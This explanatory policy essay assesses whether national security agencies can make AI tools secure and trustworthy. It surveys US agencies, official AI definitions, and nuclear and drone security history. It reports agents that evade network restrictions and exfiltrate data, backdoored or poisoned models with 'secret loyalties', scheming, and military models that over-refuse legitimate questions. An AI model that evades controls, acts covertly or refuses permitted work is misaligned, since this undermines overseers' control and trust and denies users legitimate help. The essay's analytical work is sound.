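# Can national security agencies make AI tools secure and trustworthy, and a source of defence?

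## The proposal and the agencies it concerns

A state's national security establishment consists of its armed forces, its intelligence services and the agencies that protect its military and secret computer systems. They work daily to keep foreign spies out of those systems, and in the 2020s that work came to include artificial intelligence. Some writers on AI risk want governments to use this skill much more. They propose that the agencies stay out of any race to build the most powerful AI, concentrate on AI tools that people can control and outsiders cannot steal or subvert, and use those tools to protect society.

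In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre writes that national security establishments can use their expertise to make AI tools "genuinely secure and trustworthy, and a true source of defense", and of national power. The proposal is a single sentence near the end of his summary. Most of the essay is a case for stopping short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches the best humans at nearly everything and acts on its own. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies.

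A later chapter, *Engineering the future*, fills this in. Governments, on Aguirre's account, have "strong experience in building controllable and secure systems" and should apply it to AI. He wants them to avoid a "Manhattan project" for AGI, after the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. His alternative is an "Apollo project", after the public programme that put astronauts on the Moon, and he gives four examples of what it could include:

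- Security mechanisms inside AI chips, with the infrastructure to manage the computing power behind powerful AI. Aguirre would build on the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip-making, and on export controls. Elsewhere in the essay he asks for hard legal caps on computation, and chips of this kind would help a government enforce them.
- A large effort in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. His example is an off-switch: engineers would prove that the system has one. People can already do this for short programs and simple properties, and he hopes that AI proof software will extend it to complex programs and perhaps to AI itself.
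- A nationwide programme to produce verifiably secure software, with AI tools rewriting the code that people use now.
- Public investment in AI for science, as a partnership between the Department of Energy and the two main federal funders of research, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. In November 2025 the Trump administration started something close to this, the Genesis Mission, whose purpose in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) is to accelerate AI for scientific discovery.

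None of the four items names an intelligence agency. The science programme would go to civilian funders, and NASA, which ran the original Apollo programme, is also a civilian agency. Aguirre refers sometimes to "governments", which certainly know how to build some controllable and secure systems, and sometimes to "national security establishments", which are a small and unusual part of government. Someone could accept the whole Apollo list and still want civilians to run it. The list leaves open what the spy agencies and the military would add, and most of the disagreement about the proposal is over this question.

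### What counts as a tool

An AI model is a program that has learned its behaviour from data. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model does well at its task. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so they are worth stealing. But nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code. This matters to an agency that has traditionally specialised in finding vulnerabilities, the flaws in software or hardware that an attacker can use. A programmer can usually trace a vulnerability in ordinary software to a faulty passage of code and rewrite it, but bad behaviour in a model mostly can't be traced to one place. An agent is a model that can act by running code, sending messages or making purchases, whereas a plain chatbot only answers.

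Aguirre sorts AI systems by their autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of what they can do) and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). Full AGI has all three at or above the level of the most capable humans. He uses "Tool AI" for any system that lacks this combination and that people can control to a degree that suits its power. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, but neither general nor very capable. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, is extremely capable at one thing. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous, and he thinks managing them will take major effort. He doesn't claim that tools are inherently safe, and likens them to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger.

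The leading agents of late 2026 are hard to fit into this scheme. On their own, they often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the same models write prose and prove theorems, so their generality and competence are plainly high. Autonomy lagged when Aguirre published in March 2025, and he could still write that most AI systems kept humans closely involved in what they were doing. That is much less true now. The agents still fall short of the best people on long, open-ended projects, and all three properties come in degrees, but this only puts the agents at the edge of the category, not comfortably inside it. Aguirre acknowledged in a footnote that pushing hard on one property tends to raise the other two.

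*Keep the Future Human* also sets a stricter test, and the agents do worse on it. Any system with some autonomy must come with a guarantee that limits what it can do. The guarantee must include a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure, as engineers supply in other safety-critical fields. Frontier agents do not come with one. In October 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies published ten practices for handling "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions outside its user's intent. The examples are agents that get round network restrictions, move sensitive data where it should not go, or find and exploit vulnerabilities to gain access. The publication suggests that the agencies do not think the technology's guarantees rule out such incidents.

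"Tool" is perhaps best read as describing a model together with the access and independence it is given. Most people would call a frontier model a tool if it only answers an analyst's questions and has no access to anything else, but the same model may not be a tool once it has passwords and a day to work unsupervised. On this reading the agencies have a role, because security work has long included deciding who and what may have access to a system. The reading also narrows the proposal. Aguirre expects tools to be manageable at least while they stay "comparable in power and capability to today's most cutting-edge systems". He was writing in early 2025, so his optimism does not automatically extend to the models that agencies are handling at the end of 2026.

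### Related proposals and the rival view

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, reached a similar idea from a different starting point. Since 2023 he has argued for "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, the view that society should speed up technologies that favour defence over attack and prefer those that do not concentrate power. Aguirre cites the idea with approval, but Buterin's version is far less favourable to state agencies because decentralisation is one of its aims.

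In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, argue that present US defence plans cannot preserve security on their own, because major weapons take decades to build and AI may shorten the time an adversary needs to find a way round them. They want wholly new elements of defence as well as repairs to the old ones. But their recommendations go well beyond what an agency limited to tools would do, since they include a large programme to discover what threats AI can create and closer partnerships to bring frontier models into national security work.

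A strategy from the research organisation RAND, summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, also includes reforming the security institutions. RAND aims to keep American options open while nobody knows how AI will develop, so it does not choose between Aguirre and his opponents.

Those opponents think the state should build the most powerful AI itself, or at least drive the effort. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, found that model too narrow and preferred one like the Apollo programme, involving the whole of society. Their version of Apollo was still meant to produce AGI, so readers cannot tell from the label alone which side a writer is on.

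The argument for building AGI is that if it gives its owner a decisive military advantage, a country that limits itself to well-secured tools could lose to one that does not, however good the tools are. Aguirre rejects this premise because he expects AGI to absorb the power of whoever builds it. The *Keep the Future Human* website now promotes his later essay on this claim, *Control Inversion*. He also thinks a government project would do little to speed up AI development, because companies already put so much money and talent into it, and that it would provoke a Chinese counterpart, make international limits harder to agree and alarm countries such as Russia.

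The point about speed seems right, but it also raises a problem for Aguirre. If companies are already going as fast as they can, the race will continue even if a government declines to join it. In the rest of the essay, his answer is for governments to cap the computation that anyone may use, which would keep AGI from being built at all. The United States has adopted no such cap. Agencies that tried the proposal in 2026 would therefore be doing so without a part that Aguirre thought essential, and they would have to secure whatever the companies produce.

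The nuclear comparison has critics, including Gibbons (2026), who argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that it is misdirecting AI policy. Some people want state control for reasons that have little to do with racing. Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* for taking the technology away from its present owners because he thinks oligarchs should not control something so dangerous.

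### Which agency does what

The NSA is the American agency closest to the proposal. It is part of the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. It gathers signals intelligence by intercepting foreign communications and breaking into foreign systems. It also protects the US government's most sensitive systems, so its mission includes both attack and defence. Its director, General Joshua Rudd, also heads US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks.

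The current basis for the protective work is the White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 12 June (NSPM-12). It replaced directives from 1990 and 2022, and under it the NSA director serves as "National Manager" for national security systems. Legally, these are federal information systems that involve intelligence, cryptology for national security, the command of military forces, or weapons (House Republican Policy Committee, 2026). The National Manager produces the codes and keys for these systems, approves security products, and runs a technical centre that evaluates and certifies security. The director's staff also examine the systems for weaknesses that a foreign service could exploit, but they must first tell the chief information officer of the agency that owns the system.

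When a threat is serious, the National Manager can order an agency head, by emergency directive, to take any lawful action on such a system. This power extends to systems that a contractor runs for the agency. It would presumably cover a commercial AI model inside a secret military network, but not the same company's public chatbot. A committee chaired by a member of the National Security Council staff sets the standing rules. Its members include the NSA director, the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the White House budget office, all represented by deputies or chief information officers.

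The NSA's firmest authority covers the government's own secrets, but Aguirre is concerned about an enormous "attack surface" across society, most of which lies in hospitals, banks, power companies and ordinary people's devices. An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave the NSA director a part in assessing frontier models, the most capable models of their time, but that role does not include a duty to defend the public.

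The NSA's specialist unit for AI began in 2023 as the AI Security Center. Its stated purpose is to promote secure AI in national security systems and among defence contractors. The NSA's page *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes the work as protecting AI systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" in government (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the order applies to letters, websites and policy documents, and that Trump thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake. The NSA was using the unit's new name by 20 October, so the order is the obvious reason for the change.

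In the order, "super intelligence" is a new name for whatever US law already defines as AI, so American agencies now use the term even for a spam filter. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, noted that some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate. The usage is also confusing to read alongside Aguirre, who argues that nobody should build superintelligence.

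The AI security unit's place within the NSA is unsettled. In September, Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that Rudd was replacing the agency's directorates with centres for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. His sources said the aim was to get intelligence to battlefields faster. They could not say what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the NSA's office for working with industry, which houses the unit.

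The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and helps the operators of power, water and other essential services. ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists new tasks under the June order for Homeland Security, acting through CISA, and for the Treasury. These include new security guidance and an AI-focused clearinghouse where government and industry can find and fix software vulnerabilities. CISA has the remit closest to defending society at large of all the American bodies. Under NSPM-12, its director may recommend advisers to the committee on national security systems but has no seat on it.

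The other civilian body is CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing. Since the renaming its full title has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It tests models and writes guidance on testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a request by CAISI's parent institute for public comment on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a person gains from using a model. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the centre's budget at $10 million a year and said it had no permanent leader. CAISI is still formally civilian, but it has moved closer to the White House. Two former officials told the AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials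 to move to White House* (2026) had reported a plan in October to move three senior officials there.

Britain is a useful comparison because a well-funded civilian body does much of the AI testing there and can draw on an intelligence agency. That agency is GCHQ, which handles signals intelligence and is the NSA's closest counterpart, with the same two duties of spying and protection. Its public-facing part, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises companies and citizens and helps with serious attacks. Neither is military, but both count as part of the national security establishment because they belong to an intelligence service. The civilian body is the AI Security Institute, which sits outside that establishment in the government's science and technology department. It tests frontier models and publishes much of what it finds. By the AP's figures, its budget is about eight times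 CAISI's.

### The six premises

Aguirre does not set out his proposal as a step-by-step argument. To get from "these agencies are good at security" to "they can make AI trustworthy and defend society with it", though, one has to accept at least six claims:

1. National security agencies build secure systems well.
2. Their skill carries over to AI, including models whose inner workings nobody can read.
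3. AI that is secure helps defenders more than it helps attackers.
4. Agencies that also break into other people's systems will put defence first when the two duties conflict.
5. People outside the agencies can check the work.
6. The public shares the benefit, along with the armed forces and the secret networks.

The argument needs all of them. If the engineers are excellent but their methods fail on neural networks, AI will remain as insecure as it was. If the methods work but the secured AI is just as useful for attack, society may be no safer. If an agency keeps the flaws it finds for its own operations, everyone else remains exposed to them. Outside checks are needed because "trustworthy" means that evidence justifies relying on the AI, and if only the builder can see that evidence, everyone else has to take the builder's word. Securing AI only on military networks might still be worthwhile,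 but it would not be the defence of society that Aguirre describes.

Someone who gave each of the six claims an 80 per cent chance of being true, and treated them as independent, should give only about a 26 per cent chance that all six are true. The claims are not really independent, since an agency that outsiders can check, for instance, has more reason to put defence first. But the calculation is still a good reason not to judge the proposal by its most plausible claim. More modest plans need fewer of the claims to be true. For example, a plan for the agencies to help AI companies guard their weights against foreign spies depends mainly on the first two.

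## What it means for an AI system to be secure and trustworthy

Aguirre asks for AI tools that are both secure and trustworthy, two terms that are easy to confuse. In *Keep the Future Human* he insists on both for any AI used in weapons or command systems, and adds that current AI "simply is not" either. The first two premises of the argument are that the agencies build secure systems well and that this skill carries over to AI. If true, they show at most that the agencies can make AI secure. How close that comes to making it trustworthy depends on how much more "trustworthy" means than "secure".

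### Security

Specialists usually divide security into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means only people with permission can access information. Integrity means nobody has corrupted the system or its data, and availability means the system works when people need it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives an AI example of each. A spy who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality. Someone who plants a backdoor, hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on, breaches integrity. An attacker who floods a data centre with traffic until the model stops responding breaches availability.

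Banerjee and Aarne think companies already look after availability, because they lose customers during outages, and that integrity gets the least attention. Integrity is also where AI differs most from ordinary software. A security tool can flag code that an intruder has altered, but an intruder who adds bad examples to the training data makes the model learn the wrong thing without leaving any altered code to flag.

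An AI system can leak confidential information even when nobody has broken into it. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, describes an AI tool that can read files its user does not have permission to see. When the user asks for a summary, the tool includes information from those files.

Whether an AI system is secure and trustworthy depends on rules that somebody has chosen. The security engineer Ross Anderson (2020), in *What Is Security Engineering?*, calls security "a terribly overloaded word". A company might take it to mean being able to read all its employees' email, while the employees might take it to mean being able to write email that the company can't read. Anderson finds "system" nearly as ambiguous. Manufacturers and evaluators tend to mean a component, while a business usually means the component plus the software, the staff and the customers.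 Some products were certified because their hardware was secure, but had serious security failures when they ran a particular application. A certificate for an AI model alone would have the same weakness, since much of the danger from an agent depends on the passwords and files that its operators give it.

### The official definitions

The main American definitions are in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June. It applies to the armed forces, the intelligence services and other agencies with a national security role, and it requires the AI they adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The definitions are short:

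- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, "without failure, under given conditions".
- Robustness is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some that the designers did not intend.
- Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior" of a system so that it pursues given objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor what a system does, and with what results, and to correct it when necessary.
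- AI security is the use of suitable protections to ensure confidentiality, integrity and availability. It runs from design to deployment, and from the chips up to the applications.

The NSA's formula, keeping AI from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", sounds broader. Learning the wrong thing covers poisoned training data and revealing it covers leaks, but doing the wrong thing could include almost any bad behaviour. The NSA's next sentence narrows the meaning to protection from digital attacks, theft and damage. That probably excludes a model that gives a commander bad advice because it was poorly trained, with no enemy involved.

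A definition of "trustworthy" has to come from a civilian source. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework the institute is now revising, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Some closely match the presidential memorandum, but others have no counterpart in it.

| Characteristic in NIST's list | Rough meaning | Treatment in NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Works correctly in its intended use | Defines reliability and robustness |
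| Safe | Does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | No definition |
| Secure and resilient | Keeps confidentiality, integrity and availability, and withstands shocks | Defines AI security |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can find out about it and its outputs | Makes commanders and agency heads accountable; no definition of transparency |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how it works and what its outputs mean | No definition |
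| Privacy-enhanced | Protects people from intrusion and observation | Requires agencies to obey privacy law |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Does not discriminate harmfully | Bars "ideological bias"; no definition of fairness |

Where NSPM-11 covers accountability and privacy, it gives duties to people, whereas NIST's characteristics are mostly properties of the system itself, which someone could in principle test. Other documents may fill some of the gaps. The White House also ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems, which should match the civilian rules where appropriate, and a classified annex, which won't reassure the public because they can't read it.

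NSPM-11 is stronger on control than NIST's list. NIST mentions shutdown and human intervention only as ways to make a system safer, while the White House made steerability and controllability separate requirements. Aguirre would presumably welcome that, since control is most of what he means by a tool. But NIST considers trustworthiness "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", and lists "highly secure but unfair" systems as undesirable. If that is right, an agency can't make up for the missing characteristics with extremely good security.

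### Trusted and trustworthy

Security engineers also distinguish "trustworthy" from "trusted". Anderson uses a definition he attributes to the NSA, in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy and a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. In his example, an NSA employee who sold secret keys to a Chinese diplomat in a toilet at Baltimore airport would be trusted but not trustworthy.

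Trusting a model in this sense means being exposed to harm if it fails. An agency trusts a model as soon as it connects the model to secret files, whether or not the model is trustworthy. NSPM-11 directs agencies to make frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay", so agencies may well come to trust models before anyone can show that the models are trustworthy.

*Introduction* (2007), a draft textbook chapter by the computer scientist Fred Schneider, defines a trustworthy system as one that does everything its users expect and nothing they don't, even under attack or when operators make mistakes. There must also be "some compelling basis to believe" that it will do so. This definition is more practical than a guarantee against failure, which no one can give for a complicated system. Although Schneider's subject is computer security, he treats attacks as only one of the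 things that undermine trustworthiness.

The evidence for an AI system's performance should be considered separately from the performance itself. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the Sandia and Los Alamos weapons laboratories, scores AI systems on five dimensions, one of which is how well people know the system's performance. A mediocre system can get full marks on that dimension if somebody has measured it thoroughly. This is sensible, because users who know when a tool goes wrong can stop relying on it at the right moment, which they can't do with even an excellent tool if nobody has measured it.

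### Where the two come apart

Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". The word "secret" matters because a developer could plant a backdoor in its own model, then protect the model perfectly against theft, alteration and disruption. A definition that only ruled out tampering by outsiders would pass this model, and most of the usual protections would help hide the backdoor by keeping out people who might find it. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about "secret loyalties", which would lead a model to work covertly for someone without needing a trigger. They judged current models incapable of scheming like this but thought that might change soon. Stronger protection against outsiders doesn't rule out either problem, so an agency has to examine the model and its training.

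An analyst may be right to rely on a well-behaved model today even if its weights are badly guarded. But someone could steal the weights, and people who have a model's weights can usually strip out its safety measures. *Keep the Future Human* makes this point about models whose developers publish the weights. The copies could then harm the public, even if the original never misbehaves. They could eventually put the analyst at risk too, because a thief can practise attacks on a copy until one works on the original.

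A model that obeys its commander in everything, including an unlawful order, could fully meet the definitions of steerability and controllability. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan call such systems "AI henchmen" in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025). They recall Justice Sonia Sotomayor's hypothetical in which a president orders Navy commandos to assassinate a political rival. Human commandos would have a legal duty to refuse and could be prosecuted if they complied, but an AI agent has no punishment to fear. The paper also imagines AI agents at the tax agency that pick the government's opponents for audits and leave no record of that decision. This example seems more worrying because the abuse might go unnoticed. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want Congress to fund government AI agents only if the government first shows that the agents will refuse to break core laws.

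In NSPM-11, the White House instead defines the chain of command in terms of a "lawful objective" and holds commanders responsible for keeping the use of AI within the law. The model has no duty to refuse anything. There are reasons to hesitate before giving it one. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of the idea, objects that deep learning systems are not code in the ordinary sense and that nobody can reduce their behaviour to fixed rules. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan themselves acknowledge that a secret phrase might turn off the legal limits. They also leave partly unresolved whether the requirement would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. If a president's and a model's interpretations of the law conflict, someone has to decide which prevails, and security engineers have no special claim to make that decision.

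The opposite failure, refusing a lawful order, is easier to measure. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models with 221 realistic questions, written by US Army veterans, that a model might treat as unsafe. DeepSeek R1 refused 26 per cent, Claude 4.5 Opus 45 per cent, GPT 5.2 95 per cent and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite 98 per cent. The researchers chose questions that were likely to provoke refusals, so these rates don't show how often a soldier would be refused in ordinary work. They also work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models, and newer models have since replaced several of those they tested. But the results show that a model can be nearly useless for some legitimate military work even when nobody has attacked it.

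FitzGerald and colleagues want closed military models that never refuse a legitimate question, but someone still has to judge which questions are legitimate. Unless training can teach a model to tell lawful orders from unlawful ones, removing its refusals will make it carry out unlawful orders too.

### For what, and to whom

Anyone who calls a model trustworthy has to specify for what task and to whom. The task matters because mistakes are more serious in some tasks than in others. Steinmetz and colleagues note that an analyst working on nuclear non-proliferation has different needs from a curious student.

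A commander mostly needs the system to work under fire and to stay switched on, and NSPM-11 has rules to stop vendors from disabling it. A citizen might accept all of that and still want to know whether the government will use the system to watch her. The memorandum forbids unlawful surveillance, but *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, dismisses such assurances as lip service. Stronger security does little to reassure a citizen who distrusts the government that controls the system.

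An ally that relies on American military AI would like the same assurance that the Pentagon now demands from its own suppliers, that no outside party can disable the system or quietly change it, but for the ally that outside party might be the US government.

Whether an AI system is trustworthy is a factual question once people have specified the task and the user. The answers for different users overlap a good deal, because commanders, citizens and allies all lose if a hostile intelligence service plants a backdoor. The case for using the security agencies' skills is strongest where these users' interests coincide.

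### A number and a reason to believe it

Aguirre would judge whether an AI system is in fact secure and trustworthy by the guarantee he demands of autonomous systems in *Keep the Future Human*, which is a failure probability with a reason to believe it. He borrows this practice from engineers, who publish figures such as the mean time between failures and back them with a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

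A claim that an AI system is secure and trustworthy is weak unless it includes both a failure rate and good reasons to believe that rate. A developer who promises one failure in a million uses after a few hundred tests without a failure has almost no reason to believe that figure. Another developer might describe careful training and many layers of protection, which give some reason for confidence, but nobody could tell from that description whether the system fails once a day or once a century.

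Engineers use safety integrity levels to grade protective equipment by how often it may fail when it is needed. In the version that *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) gives, a level 1 system may fail on 1 to 10 per cent of those occasions, and a level 4 system on 0.001 to 0.01 per cent. Over 10,000 occasions, the expected number of failures is up to 1,000 at level 1 and at most one at level 4.

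These numbers are much harder to give when a system faces attackers. A failure rate describes how often a system goes wrong across the situations its testers expect. An attacker looks for an input that breaks the system and then uses it every time, so a flaw that appears once in a million ordinary uses may appear in every attack. Anderson observes that ordinary systems engineering, including testing, deals only with "error and mischance rather than malice". The agencies' long experience of malice therefore contributes to the kind of guarantee Aguirre wants.

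But even with experience of malice, it is hard to put a probability on what a clever opponent will think of next year, which may be one reason Aguirre puts so much hope in mathematical proof. A proof that humans can shut a system down would cover hostile inputs as well as innocent ones, provided its assumptions match the system in use. He concedes that getting close to zero failures would probably take "quite different AI architectures", so proof offers little help with the models that agencies are adopting now.

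### Who sets the threshold

Even when a number is well supported, someone still has to decide how low it must be. In April 2025, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued that AI developers were making that decision for everyone else, partly by changing the meaning of established terms.

Khlaaf and Myers West start their history with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civil nuclear power. Starr separated measuring a risk from deciding how much of it to accept. Experts could estimate how many people a reactor might kill, but in a democracy they had to leave the decision to the public and its representatives. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, in line with routine risks that people already accept. Starr did this work during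 a nuclear arms race, as Khlaaf and Myers West stress, and people now cite an arms race as the reason for skipping the same step with AI.

In this tradition, "safety" means that a system, in a particular use, does not harm people or their surroundings beyond a tolerable level. AI developers often use the word for alignment, which is getting a model to pursue the goals people intend, or for limits on dangerous capabilities. A traditional safety case shows that a system meets a threshold set by a separate risk analysis. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework used the safety case to set the threshold itself. The meaning of "red-teaming" has also changed. In security, it is a realistic staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one. In AI, it usually means testing whether a model will produce something harmful.

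They warn that an official may read a familiar term, assume that the familiar standard still applies, and approve a system that would have failed the old tests. The threshold would then drop without anyone having decided to lower it. They want governments to set thresholds through public deliberation, keep the military's established testing standards, and move away from "trustworthy" AI frameworks, which they consider hollow.

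Khlaaf and Myers West document the change in vocabulary well, but they have less evidence that it has lowered a particular defence threshold. Their gravest examples are Israeli systems used in Gaza, including software that estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data and so missed children without phones. That is damning, but an army can field badly tested software regardless of how a company defines a safety case.

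A defender of the newer methods can reply that the older ones miss much of what is dangerous about frontier models. An integrity level describes how often a system fails at a specified job, but a frontier model has no single job. It may do the most harm when it works perfectly, for instance by helping someone break into a power company. Testing what the model can do is a reasonable way to find out whether it could give such help. Khlaaf and Myers West also treat harmful autonomous behaviour as speculative. That was easier to do in April 2025 than after October 2026, when the NSA and other agencies published advice on agents that evade restrictions. They accept that setting thresholds can take years or decades, while agencies are adopting models now. They also accept that careful safety thinking can improve capability tests, so the disagreement is narrower than their tone suggests.

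This seems to justify the new tests much better than it justifies the borrowed labels. A test of whether a model can help a hacker doesn't measure how often the model will mistake an ambulance for a troop carrier. A commander who needs that error rate shouldn't accept the hacking test as a substitute, even if both are labelled "safety".

NSPM-11 is awkward for both sides. The White House left "safety" and "trustworthy" undefined and used an older engineering vocabulary of reliability, testing and verification, much as Khlaaf and Myers West would like. But the published text sets no acceptable failure rate, the kind of public threshold that used to give those terms force. No frontier model meets its standard of "without failure", read literally. The White House told the NSA director and the Director of National Intelligence to propose standard test methods, parts of which may stay classified.

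### What security skill can supply

Anderson thinks a dependable system needs a policy stating what it should achieve, mechanisms to carry out the policy, assurance that the mechanisms work, and incentives for the people who look after it. Security agencies are likely to be strongest on mechanisms and on assurance against attackers. They can check whether anyone has copied or altered a model's weights, and try to break a system before an enemy does. Banerjee and Aarne would give some of this work to private companies. In the exercises they propose, intelligence teams would test the security of AI infrastructure, while machine-learning security companies would try to poison the models.

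Skill with security mechanisms doesn't ensure a good policy. Anderson's example is the hijackers of 11 September 2001, who took knives through airport security when the rules permitted blades of up to three inches. The screeners correctly applied a bad policy, and an agency that perfectly secures an AI henchman does the same.

Deciding which orders a model should refuse, and how many failures are too many, is partly a matter of law and politics. An agency's excellent record of keeping secrets is little evidence that it would decide these questions well. Aguirre's premise that security skill carries over to AI could therefore be true, and the resulting tools could still be untrustworthy. Someone with the authority would first have to set the model's purpose and acceptable failure rate, and the agency would then have to show that the model serves that purpose and stays within that rate.

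## How well these agencies have built secure systems before

The first premise is that national security agencies build secure systems well. Their record varies too much for an average to mean much. American engineers have built nuclear weapons that a thief with a full set of drawings should be unable to set off, but testers for the same Department of Defense once guessed the administrator password of another weapon in nine seconds. The differences between the good systems and the bad ones suggest which AI systems the agencies could secure.

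### Locks on nuclear weapons

According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, part of its handbook on nuclear weapons, a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the "always/never rule". The two requirements conflict, because almost anything that makes a weapon harder to misuse also adds a way for it to fail when a crew needs it.

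In the early 1960s the "never" half depended heavily on trust. Ross Anderson's *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) describes a visit to a German airfield, where an aircraft loaded with working nuclear weapons was ready to take off with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine, who said he would shoot the pilot to stop an unauthorised takeoff. One of the visitors told him to shoot the bomb instead. President Kennedy then ordered technical controls on the 7,000 American weapons assigned to NATO commands. Officials told Congress the controls were meant to keep the bombs from foreigners, but Kennedy's science adviser was at least as worried about a rogue American officer.

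The permissive action link (PAL) is a coded switch that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. The crew has the weapon and a distant headquarters has the code, so neither a thief nor a rogue officer can use the weapon alone, which meets the "never" requirement. The "always" requirement is harder to meet, because the code has to reach the crew quickly along with the president's order. The president might want to unlock one batch of weapons, such as all the nuclear artillery in Germany, with a single message. But a technician who unlocks one bomb to change its battery must not learn the code for the rest. Each weapon's code is therefore calculated from a master code in a way that nobody can reverse. The codes also grew from 4 digits to 12, which raised the number of possibilities from ten thousand to a trillion.

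The weapons can also disable themselves when someone tampers with them, because a thief might otherwise cut out the lock. The goal is that even someone with the weapon, the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory can't cause a nuclear explosion without the code. When engineers tested a control device that destroys itself, fragments of chip a millimetre across survived, so they rewrote the software to store each key in two parts, more than a millimetre apart. Rival agencies also try to defeat the designs.

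Department of Defense rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of premature nuclear detonation over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and one in a million for each accident, such as a plane crash. This is close to the guarantee Aguirre wants for AI, a failure rate with a reason to believe it. But these limits only cover accidental detonation. The published goal for the weapon's lock describes an attacker and includes no probability.

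The PAL's history is also less impressive than its design. Work started in about 1961, and twenty years later about half the American warheads in Europe still had four-digit locks. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair said that Strategic Air Command kept the authorisation codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, though others say this was only one of the codes involved. In 2007 the Air Force flew six live warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake and didn't notice they were gone for 36 hours. Five separate checks should have caught the error. If each check missed one mistake in ten, independently of the others, all five would fail only once in 100,000 mistakes. In practice people relied on one another and skipped steps. Anderson concludes that nuclear controls suffer from the same design bugs and careless operation as everything else.

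Nobody is publicly known to have defeated a PAL on a stolen weapon, or to have had the chance to try. The case that the lock is secure therefore depends mostly on the hostile testing.

### A helicopter that resisted its attackers

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) is a better-documented success. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, funded it from 2012. Researchers developed their methods on a small quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that, at the start, a red team of professional hackers took over the quadcopter in several ways and compromised the helicopter within an hour.

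The engineers chose a few requirements instead of trying to prove that the whole aircraft was safe. One was that it executes only well-formed commands from its ground station. They arranged the software so that these requirements depended on as little code as possible. One of the helicopter's two computers flies it, and the other, the mission computer, communicates with the ground and runs the camera. The engineers installed seL4 on the mission computer, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof that its code matches its specification. seL4 keeps programs in separate compartments that can communicate only through channels the designers have listed. The team rewrote critical programs in a language that rules out common memory errors, and generated the final system automatically from a checked design. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux, in its own compartment.

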